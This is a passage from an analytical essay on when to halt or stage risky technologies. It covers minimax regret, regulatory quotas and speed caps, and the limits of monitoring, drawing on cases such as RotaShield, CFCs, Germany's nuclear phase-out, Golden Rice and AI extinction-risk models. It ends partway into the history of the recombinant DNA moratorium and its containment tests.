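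A plan can also run out of alternatives. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft environmental impact statement, compares ways of dividing the water of a shrinking river. In critically dry futures, even large and unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the amount of stored water.

### How large the first stage should be

The economist Charles Manski has used minimax regret to work out how many people should get a new option when its value is uncertain. Suppose the existing option is worth a known amount *m*, and the new one is worth somewhere between *L*, which is lower than *m*, and *U*, which is higher. If a share *s* of the population gets the new option, the largest regrets are:

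- (1 − *s*)(*U* − *m*) if the new option turns out as well as possible, because the rest of the population missed it
- *s*(*m* − *L*) if it turns out as badly as possible, because some people got it

Raising the share makes the regret from missing out smaller and the regret from harm larger. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal, which gives:

*s* = (*U* − *m*)/(*U* − *L*)

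With *L* = −1,000, *m* = 0 and *U* = 100, the share is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The largest regret is then about 91, compared with 100 for a halt and 1,000 for full release.

This argument for staging gives a specific size for the first stage without using probabilities, and it also shows how to expand. If the first stage establishes that the loss can't exceed 100, the share of people who get the new option rises to 100/200, or 50%. If it establishes that the new option is at least as good as the old one, everyone should get it.

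The advantage over a halt is small, though. The 9% release reduces the largest regret only from 100 to 91, and it risks a loss of 91 that a halt would avoid. Someone who gives extra weight to losses could reasonably prefer a halt. The rule also needs a figure for *L*, and unawareness can make it impossible to provide one.

More importantly, the formula holds only if releasing the technology to 9% of people does 9% of the damage. If any release, however small, causes the whole loss, the regret in the bad case is 1,000. The best choice is then to release it to no one, which keeps the largest regret to 100.

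Minimax regret can favor a halt even if the harm isn't all-or-nothing. Suppose a fixed part of the 1,000 comes with the first use and the rest scales with exposure. If the fixed part is 50, the best share falls from 9% to just under 5%. If it is 100 or more, the best share is zero. On these assumptions, minimax regret favors a halt once the damage from the first use equals the whole possible benefit.

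### Free experiments up to a quota

Manski's rule treats society as a single planner. In practice, a company often runs the trials, learns things that the regulator doesn't know, and bears only part of any harm. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives a regulator the best guaranteed outcome whatever the company learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a simple rule is enough. The company pays a fixed fee to start, develops the technology at no further charge up to a hard quota, and then has to stop. The fee equals the company's expected gain from developing up to the quota if it learned nothing along the way. The regulator chooses the quota using its current beliefs and the combined interests of the company and society. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test products while exempt from some of the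 usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology.

The company is free to decide whether to stop before it reaches the quota because its decision to stop is informative. If a company that bears only part of the harm still wants to stop, it must have learned something bad enough that society would want to stop too. A charge for each further step would make that decision less informative, since the company might then stop a useful project just to save money.

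The quota protects society when the company wants to continue but shouldn't. Suppose each stage of a project earns 10 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, each stage has a 10% chance of a disaster that costs society 1,000, of which the company would pay 200. Considering only the next stage, the company expects to gain if the chance that the technology is dangerous is below 33%, but society expects to gain only if that chance is below about 9%.

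Now suppose the chance starts at 30%, so the company goes ahead. Every stage without a disaster is real evidence of safety.

| Stages without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Company wants to continue | Society wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 13% | Yes | No |
| 14 | 9% (just under the limit) | Yes | Yes |

The company is right to become more confident, but from society's point of view, its confidence justifies continuing only after it has completed 14 stages. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 77% chance that the disaster will have happened by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo call it "weak optimism" when the company is optimistic enough to continue but society, with the same information, would stop.

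They prove that, under many other rules, the regulator does worst with this kind of learning, where only bad news can arrive and the company continues as long as none does. In some of their examples, the expected loss without regulation has no limit. For instance, if each stage halves the chance that the company is wrong but triples the damage if it is, the expected loss grows by 50% with each stage. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash.

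A hard quota stops even a company that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish that company from one that is only weakly optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator adjust the quota as it learns, but not just because the company has become more confident. The recombinant DNA guidelines loosened over time in a similar way. Under this approach, a regulator without its own experts has little basis for raising the quota.

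### A limit on speed

In the 2026 model behind their speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company can't reduce a technology's scale after expanding it, and that the regulator can cap the scale at each date. The best cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap rises when the evidence is good enough and otherwise stays the same. The company pays no fee and can expand more slowly than the cap allows.

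There is a proof that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company learns and however little it cares about harm to others. A company that stays below the cap gives up some profit now to keep its options open. Society benefits from that caution too, because it has more to lose than the company does.

Among the rules with the best guarantee, the cap is also the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever happens, at least when the technology can have only a finite number of scales. Under the others, a company might push ahead in the hope that the regulator will back down.

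Time can make a technology safer as well as better understood. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which people gradually find ways to prevent the harm, such as vaccines or better laws, but find this harder once the technology is widely used. These assumptions strengthen the case for going slowly.

The theorem supports using a cap to enforce the regulator's preferred path, but it doesn't settle the choice between staging and a halt, because the cap can start at zero. If the regulator's information is bad enough, the best path begins with a moratorium, and the cap rises only when people have learned enough over time.

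The model also assumes that harm is zero when nobody uses the technology and grows continuously with use, so a small enough release does very little harm. One could represent a catastrophe from a single release by allowing only two scales, none and full. The cap would then stay at zero until waiting alone had made full release worthwhile.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, for the reason given in their earlier paper.

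### What monitoring can detect

The earlier figure of a possible 0.3% risk after 1,000 safe uses is the usual 95% upper limit on the risk. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of harm, the probability of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5% when *np* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

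A hundred trials without harm leave a possible risk of up to about 3% per trial, and 10,000 leave up to about 0.03%. Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million trials. The approximation breaks down when there are very few trials, but the exact calculation shows that a single trial without harm leaves a possible risk of up to 95%. This is a serious problem for a technology that affects the whole planet at once, because there is only one planet to test it on.

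The vaccine RotaShield is a good example of monitoring that worked. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea, and US regulators licensed it in August 1998. In trials before licensing, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Later estimates put the extra risk at around one in 10,000, so trials of that size would produce only about one extra case on average.

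The pattern became visible once doctors were giving the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of infants. In July 1999, after 15 reports of intussusception, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The companies behind the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no cases in 60,000 infants would rule out a risk above one in 20,000. In practice the trials could show somewhat less, because some infants get intussusception without any vaccine.

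Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of the opposite. Companies began selling them as refrigerants around 1930, and they seemed much safer than the toxic or flammable gases they replaced. Scientists warned in 1974, more than 40 years later, that chlorine from CFCs could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, after more than 50 years of sales.

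RotaShield's harm was easy to find because it occurred in the vaccinated infants themselves, usually within two weeks of a dose, and doctors knew the condition and had somewhere to report it. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, many kilometers above the ground, where the harm built up from everyone's combined emissions and for decades nobody was looking for it. A trial of CFC refrigerators in a thousand kitchens would not have detected the damage.

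The damage from CFCs scaled with exposure, so a small release would have done very little harm. But that harm would have been far too small to detect. Staging works only if small trials do little harm and the harm becomes detectable while it is still tolerable.

The two cases also differ in how quickly stopping prevented further harm. Doctors could protect the next infant by not giving the vaccine, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and keep damaging the ozone layer long after production ends. A 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

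### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem with every attempt to regulate a new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Haasnoot and colleagues note that Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable, monitoring their effects extensively and staying flexible.

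That advice nearly defines staged deployment. But the dilemma is also one of the best objections to staging, because many small steps can lead to the same dependence as one big step. Each expansion brings in more customers, workers and investors who would lose if the technology stopped. A regulator may keep the legal power to reverse a stage long after it has become too expensive to use.

How serious a slow harm becomes depends largely on how much use of the technology grows between the start of the harm and the decision to stop. Suppose a pilot covers 1% of the economy, the harm takes three years to become visible, and governments take two more years to act. If use doubles every year, the technology will cover 32% of the economy by the time they stop it. If use grows by 20% a year, it will cover about 2.5%. Halving the pilot would only halve these figures, so for slow harms, limiting growth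 may well do more good than starting smaller.

Even a limit on how fast deployment grows can fail to reveal the slowest harms in time. A pilot covering 1% of the economy and growing 20% a year would cover all of it in about 25 years, roughly half the time between the introduction of CFCs and the discovery of the ozone hole.

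## The case for counting the cost of stopping

If a technology takes 25 years to spread, some people wait 25 years for its benefits, and a halt makes everyone wait. Many economists and some philosophers therefore treat a halt as risky too. They think people should compare its expected harms and benefits with those of going ahead, even when the probabilities are only rough estimates.

One reason is that people still need a probability even if they refuse to state one. In the original payoff table, a halt has a higher expected value than staging only if the chance of late harm is above about 5.7%. A committee that halts is acting as if the chance were at least that high, unless it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, in which case it could reasonably halt at 2%. Working out the implied odds still helps people notice inconsistent decisions, which maximin can't do because, as Harsanyi complained,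 it ignores the odds. Suppose a government spends $100 million to replace a food additive that kills one person a year, but keeps a pesticide that kills 50 and would cost the same to replace. Replacing the pesticide instead would save 49 more lives a year for the same money.

Another reason is that a halt deprives real people of the technology's benefits. If a vaccine would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year leads to as many deaths as approving a vaccine that kills 5,000. But nobody can name the people who died because of the delay, so people mostly blame regulators for the harms they allow. Some people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That might justify giving less weight to deaths from a halt, but hardly ignoring them.

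### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of this decision, using hourly data from power plants and a machine learning model to work out how much electricity each source would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and burning the extra coal polluted the air.

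In the 2019 version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues put the phase-out's cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The published version gives a lower total, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

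A rough calculation partly supports the case against the phase-out. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, the phase-out pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years, which suggests a yearly chance of only 0.1% for ten reactors. But if the worst accident would cost €5 trillion, the required reduction falls to between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points, and the decision is close because the 0.1% estimate lies within that range.

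These deaths also resulted partly from what Germany used instead. The same halt would have killed far fewer people if wind power had replaced the reactors. Estimating the harm from halting a technology therefore requires predicting what people will do instead, which is easier for electricity than for something nobody has used yet.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, point out that the rice had been available since 2000 but no country had introduced it. They ask how large any costs beyond the known ones must have seemed to governments for this delay to make sense.

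Their model includes option value, so it allows for the possibility that governments were waiting to learn about irreversible harm. For India, they found that the rice's perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year for a decade, and that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life. The delay therefore made sense only if the government put the rice's other costs at about $1,400 or more for each year of life lost.

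This method assumes that governments acted rationally and infers what they must have believed, but it doesn't measure any harm from the rice. It also treats the rice as ready in 2000, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a much better one only in 2005. In later Philippine field trials, one version yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Some of the delay would therefore have happened without any precaution, so 1.4 million is probably too high an estimate of the loss caused by caution.

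The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a campaign group, objects that American coverage of Golden Rice ignored Philippine farm organizations and the question of who controls the technology. Losing control over seeds is a real harm, and a cost-benefit analysis can include it. Opponents would then have to argue that keeping that control is worth the loss of years of children's lives. The Philippines approved commercial growing of Golden Rice in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

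### False alarms and late lessons

Two cases can't show how often precaution is a mistake. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, is the best-known attempt to count the mistakes. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't real.

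Hansen and Tickner judged only four cases to be false alarms: warning labels on saccharin, limits on food irradiation, extra corn planting against a blight, and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. They judged 28 of the other risks to be real and 32 to be still undecided. In 11 cases regulators had never acted, in 7 the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in 6 reducing one risk could increase another.

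The swine flu campaign shows that precautions can kill people. A soldier had died of a new flu strain, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. About one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The government could then still have vaccinated people later, though officials worried that they couldn't distribute the vaccine fast enough.

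The evidence for the opposite mistake, failing to act on early warnings, comes largely from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor. The 2001 volume covered selected hazards, such as asbestos, where authorities had made this mistake. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

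Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Neither collection can establish this, because the 88 cases come mostly from a few authors who were looking for overreaction, and the first volume's cases come from editors who were looking for neglect. Hansen and Tickner accepted four of the 88 complaints, but that fraction does not measure the share of precautions that were mistakes. Estimating that share would require a list of all warnings, or a random sample of them, including forgotten ones.

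The definition also makes it hard for a halt to count as a false alarm. If nobody uses a technology, there is rarely enough evidence to be confident it was safe. Genetically modified organisms are among the 32 undecided cases. If half of those cases turned out to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

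### Losses without a limit

Expected value can be hard to use when nothing limits how bad an outcome could be. Imagine a technology with a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 10, a 1 in 100 chance of a loss of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. A distribution has a "fat tail" when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

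Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that limited data naturally lead to fat tails. If future changes in living standards follow a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from past observations, no finite number of observations can rule out a much wider curve than the one they expect. Averaging over all the possible widths makes extreme outcomes more likely than under any bell curve.

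An extra unit of consumption also becomes enormously valuable as people approach having nothing. In Weitzman's "dismal theorem", as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption rises. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption therefore has no limit, however much data people have, and society should apparently give up almost anything to protect itself against the worst case.

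An analyst can remove the infinity by setting a maximum loss, but the result then depends on that maximum. In the simple example, the expected loss is about 3 if the maximum is 1,000 and about 6 if it is a million. Weitzman derives a maximum from the value people place on survival. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption. If survival is worth 1,000 times as much, it has to include losses of up to 99.9%. Weitzman thinks nobody knows which value is right for a whole civilization.

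Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. A fat tail isn't always enough, because if the chances in the simple example were 1 in 20, 1 in 400, 1 in 8,000 and so on, the tail would still be fat but the expected loss would be only 1. The theorem also assumes that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having nothing, which would justify spending almost everything to avoid any chance of ruin, however small.

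Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't make cost-benefit analysis useless in general. The theorem also doesn't favor a halt by itself, since a halt can have a fat tail of harms too. But Weitzman's practical point still applies to technologies that could kill everyone, because the result of the analysis then depends heavily on how much survival is worth.

### Growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones estimates the value of a year of life from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. In the United States, it is about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. Jones then asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

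The answer depends on γ, the measure of relative risk aversion used in Epstein's savings example. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a person gets utility of 7 − 1/*c* from a year of life, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This utility is 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, but it can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most a sixth better than today.

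Adding up this utility over time, with an effective discount rate of 2% a year, gives 325 without the AI and about 341.7 with it. If δ is the one-off chance that the AI kills everyone, using it is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × 341.7 is greater than 325, which means δ must be below 4.9%. Jones's cut-offs for other cases are:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
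|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The cut-off falls from about one in three to one in fifty as γ rises from 1 to 3, and unlimited wealth makes little difference at higher values of γ. Longer lives make a large difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. In the last column, the AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

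Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people would disagree, because survivors can rebuild and have children. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower cut-offs.

### Deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most forceful recent argument that waiting does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, counting only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to a patient's decision about risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

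In the simplest model, people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence. With superintelligence, they can expect 1,400 years, assuming their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure reflects the limits of life expectancy as a guide more than it reflects anything about AI. Few people would accept a 96% chance of dying today for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. The cut-off also falls to 33% if the AI would add only 20 years to people's lives. Bostrom's later models account for people valuing extra years less when they already have many, which makes somewhat longer delays worthwhile.

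Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. With a 50% risk at the start, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
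| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves and doesn't need to last long if it improves very quickly. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so a short pause at that point is probably worth more than an earlier one. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programs.

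The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but the actual rate is about 0.75% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because many people are young and unlikely to die soon. The harm of waiting one year is therefore about a third of the model's estimate.

A larger objection is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If only existing people count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If ten future generations of the same size count equally, a cut of 0.07 points is enough. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work but cites his 2003 paper, which shows that even very long delays could be best if they make extinction less likely.

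Waiting is still risky on that view, because something else might cause extinction in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that risk against the risk from AI. If AI has a 10% risk of causing extinction, safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, and other threats carry a 0.1% risk each year, waiting about 22 years gives the best chance of survival. Under Bostrom's basic formula, which counts only existing people, the same figures for AI risk and safety progress favor launching immediately. Much of the disagreement about delay may therefore be about whether to count future people.

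Giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution, though. In Jones's model, if the AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if the AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. Fewer deaths lead to a much larger population over time, and the model counts the extra lives as a benefit.

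### When expected value favors a halt

People who count the benefits lost by stopping can still conclude that society should stop. In a simpler model by Jones, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but also carries a yearly risk of extinction. In the model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile at first. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so people should shut the AI down immediately.

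As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth ten, a 1% risk of extinction cancels out the AI's benefit, and they should stop using it. If γ is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about a third, but if γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

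A halt is much easier to justify when people have a good substitute. Hansen and Tickner point out that limits on food irradiation did little harm because better hygiene could achieve much the same thing. Suppose a new sweetener would be worth $50 million a year more than existing ones for ten years, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $7.6 million per death, the expected harm is $760 million, which exceeds the $500 million benefit. If a two-year study costing $20 million could settle whether the sweetener is safe, the best choice would be to halt the sweetener until the study is done. The study and the delay would cost $120 million, but the sweetener would very probably be safe and still provide $400 million in benefits.

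## Whether contained tests can settle the danger: recombinant DNA

The sweetener example rests on the assumption that researchers can find out whether a product is dangerous without exposing the public to it. When they can, a temporary halt is fairly easy to defend. Recombinant DNA is probably the best-known case in which scientists stopped work on a new technology because of a harm nobody had seen, then tested for it in the laboratory.

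### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group were preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from bacteria. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish behave like cancer cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, planned to copy the viral genes inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz mentioned the plan that June at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that they stop.

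Pollack feared that the bacteria might get into a laboratory worker's gut, expose the worker to cancer-causing genes, and then spread to other people. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* asking scientists whether anyone needed to do such experiments. They never sent it because they thought the laboratory's director, James Watson, might retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

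Mertz dropped the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off too.

His restraint didn't bind anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues made it much easier to splice genes and copy them in *E. coli*. Other scientists began asking for their plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them wanted to do the kind of tumor-virus experiment Berg had given up.

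Berg and a small committee responded with an open letter, which *Science* published on July 26, 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, or combinations of resistance that don't exist in nature
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria

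The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, though some later accounts list this as a third type of suspended experiment. Other work could continue. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. Everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

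In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975, later wrote a history of the meeting, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who wondered how anyone could find out the real hazards without experimenting and "without taking a minimum of risk". Most participants agreed that research should resume behind barriers, with the strictest protection at the start and looser rules as people learned more, so staged deployment replaced the moratorium after seven months. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any laboratory then available.

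### Physical and biological containment

In 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that assigned each type of permitted experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, according to its estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment relies on organisms that are unlikely to survive if they get out.

| Level | What it required |
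|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure in the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonize the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, with about one cell in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory |
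| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

Biological containment was the more original idea. It partly answered the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, whose comments appear in *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. He argued that organisms would escape and that nobody could then stop them, whereas people could stop producing DDT.

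A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per milliliter. If someone spills a milliliter of a weakened EK2 strain, only about ten cells should survive, but if someone spills ten liters, about 100,000 should. The guidelines prohibited cultures larger than ten liters unless researchers had characterized the DNA thoroughly and shown that it contained no harmful sequences.

If the survivors can't multiply, a small spill does much less harm than a large one. Weakening the host therefore made the harm depend more on the size of the spill, as staged deployment requires. But if even one survivor could thrive, or pass its new genes to a tougher bacterium, the size of the spill would matter much less. The case for biological containment therefore depended on how K-12 behaved outside the laboratory.

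### Testing one step at a time

Researchers could study the risk of an accident without making anything dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the U.S. Congress, explained in a 1981 report that an accident with a recombinant organism would require four steps. A hazardous gene would have to get into a microbe, and the microbe would have to escape, establish itself somewhere and produce something that causes disease. If each step had a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million. Evidence that one step was extremely unlikely could therefore be enough to show that an accident was too, even if people knew little about the other steps.

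Scientists at Tufts University tested the host bacteria in mice and human volunteers, while others studied their survival in simulated spills and sewage treatment plants. In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that *E. coli* K-12 does not flourish in the human gut and that nobody had shown the permitted plasmids spreading from it to other *E. coli* there. They also concluded that K-12 could not be made harmful, even by giving it genes known to make other bacteria dangerous. This last conclusion is strong evidence because researchers had tried to make K-12 harmful and failed.

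Some fears could be checked by calculation. Newspapers had suggested that bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might colonize people and upset their hormones. Scientists at a 1980 workshop assumed that such bacteria replaced all the normal *E. coli* in the gut, that 30% of the protein they made was the precursor of insulin, and that the body absorbed all of it. They calculated that this would yield 0.6 units of insulin a day, compared with the 25 to 30 units a person normally makes. A similar calculation was less reassuring for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer. Bacteria could produce as much as the highest daily dose then used in treatment, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

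This step-by-step method dealt well with the harms people had described from cancer genes and insulin, but it couldn't give a probability for a harm that no one had thought of. The evidence about K-12 helped more with unforeseen harms, because a bacterium that can't establish itself in people is less likely to cause an epidemic of any kind.

### The polyoma experiments

The most direct test of Pollack's fear used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in rodents. Polyoma is highly infectious in laboratory animals but is not known to cause disease in people, so researchers could test something close to the worst case without putting a human tumor virus into bacteria.

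Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin published the results in *Science* in March 1979. They inserted polyoma DNA into *E. coli* using two kinds of carrier, plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and exposed mice to the recombinants. The plasmid recombinants infected no mice, whether fed to the animals or injected.

Phages carrying two copies of the viral DNA could cause infection when injected, because a mouse cell can recombine the copies into a complete viral genome. These phages were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself. Some combinations of free plasmid and viral DNA also caused infections. The feared route was therefore possible in principle, but extremely inefficient compared with ordinary infection.

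By the 3/*n* rule, a test in which none of 100 mice becomes infected still allows a 3% risk per mouse. But researchers can give animals much larger doses than a person would get in an accident. If each mouse receives a million times as many bacteria as a worker might swallow, and risk is proportional to dose, the worker's risk is at most 3 in 100 million. This reasoning assumes that mice are a good guide to people and that the bacteria don't multiply in the gut. If they did multiply, a small dose could become a large one. The polyoma experiments are therefore much more reassuring when combined with the evidence that K-12 doesn't flourish in the gut.

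Some critics did not accept this conclusion. They argued that polyoma might have some special property that stopped it from causing tumors in this form, and that other viruses might behave differently. At one meeting of the NIH's advisory committee, someone proposed repeating the experiments with several more viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment asked how many would be enough, and observed that some people would still have serious doubts no matter how many viruses researchers tested.

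The worst-case design partly answers this objection, because if the most infectious virus available does almost nothing inside bacteria, weaker ones will probably do no more. But a virus that spreads well on its own won't necessarily do best inside a bacterium, so a few more tests would have been useful.

Critics also said that cloning had given viruses a new way to spread. Others replied that there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from the bacterial DNA and cause infection. A workshop in January 1978 had concluded that a virus was probably less dangerous inside a bacterium than on its own.

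The critics gained some support in August 1979, when *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* reported that cutting the viral DNA in certain places made it markedly better at causing tumors in young hamsters. Researchers also cut DNA when they clone it, and a damaged virus might cause tumors even if it could no longer spread through the body, a danger that a test for infection could miss. But the hamsters received viral DNA directly, so the result doesn't show that living bacteria could deliver it to an animal's cells.

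The experiments probably settled Pollack's original question about tumor viruses in K-12, by any reasonable standard. They provided much less evidence about other hosts. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that all the experiments had used one genus of bacteria, and that researchers might need to assess other hosts, such as yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, separately.

### How the rules loosened

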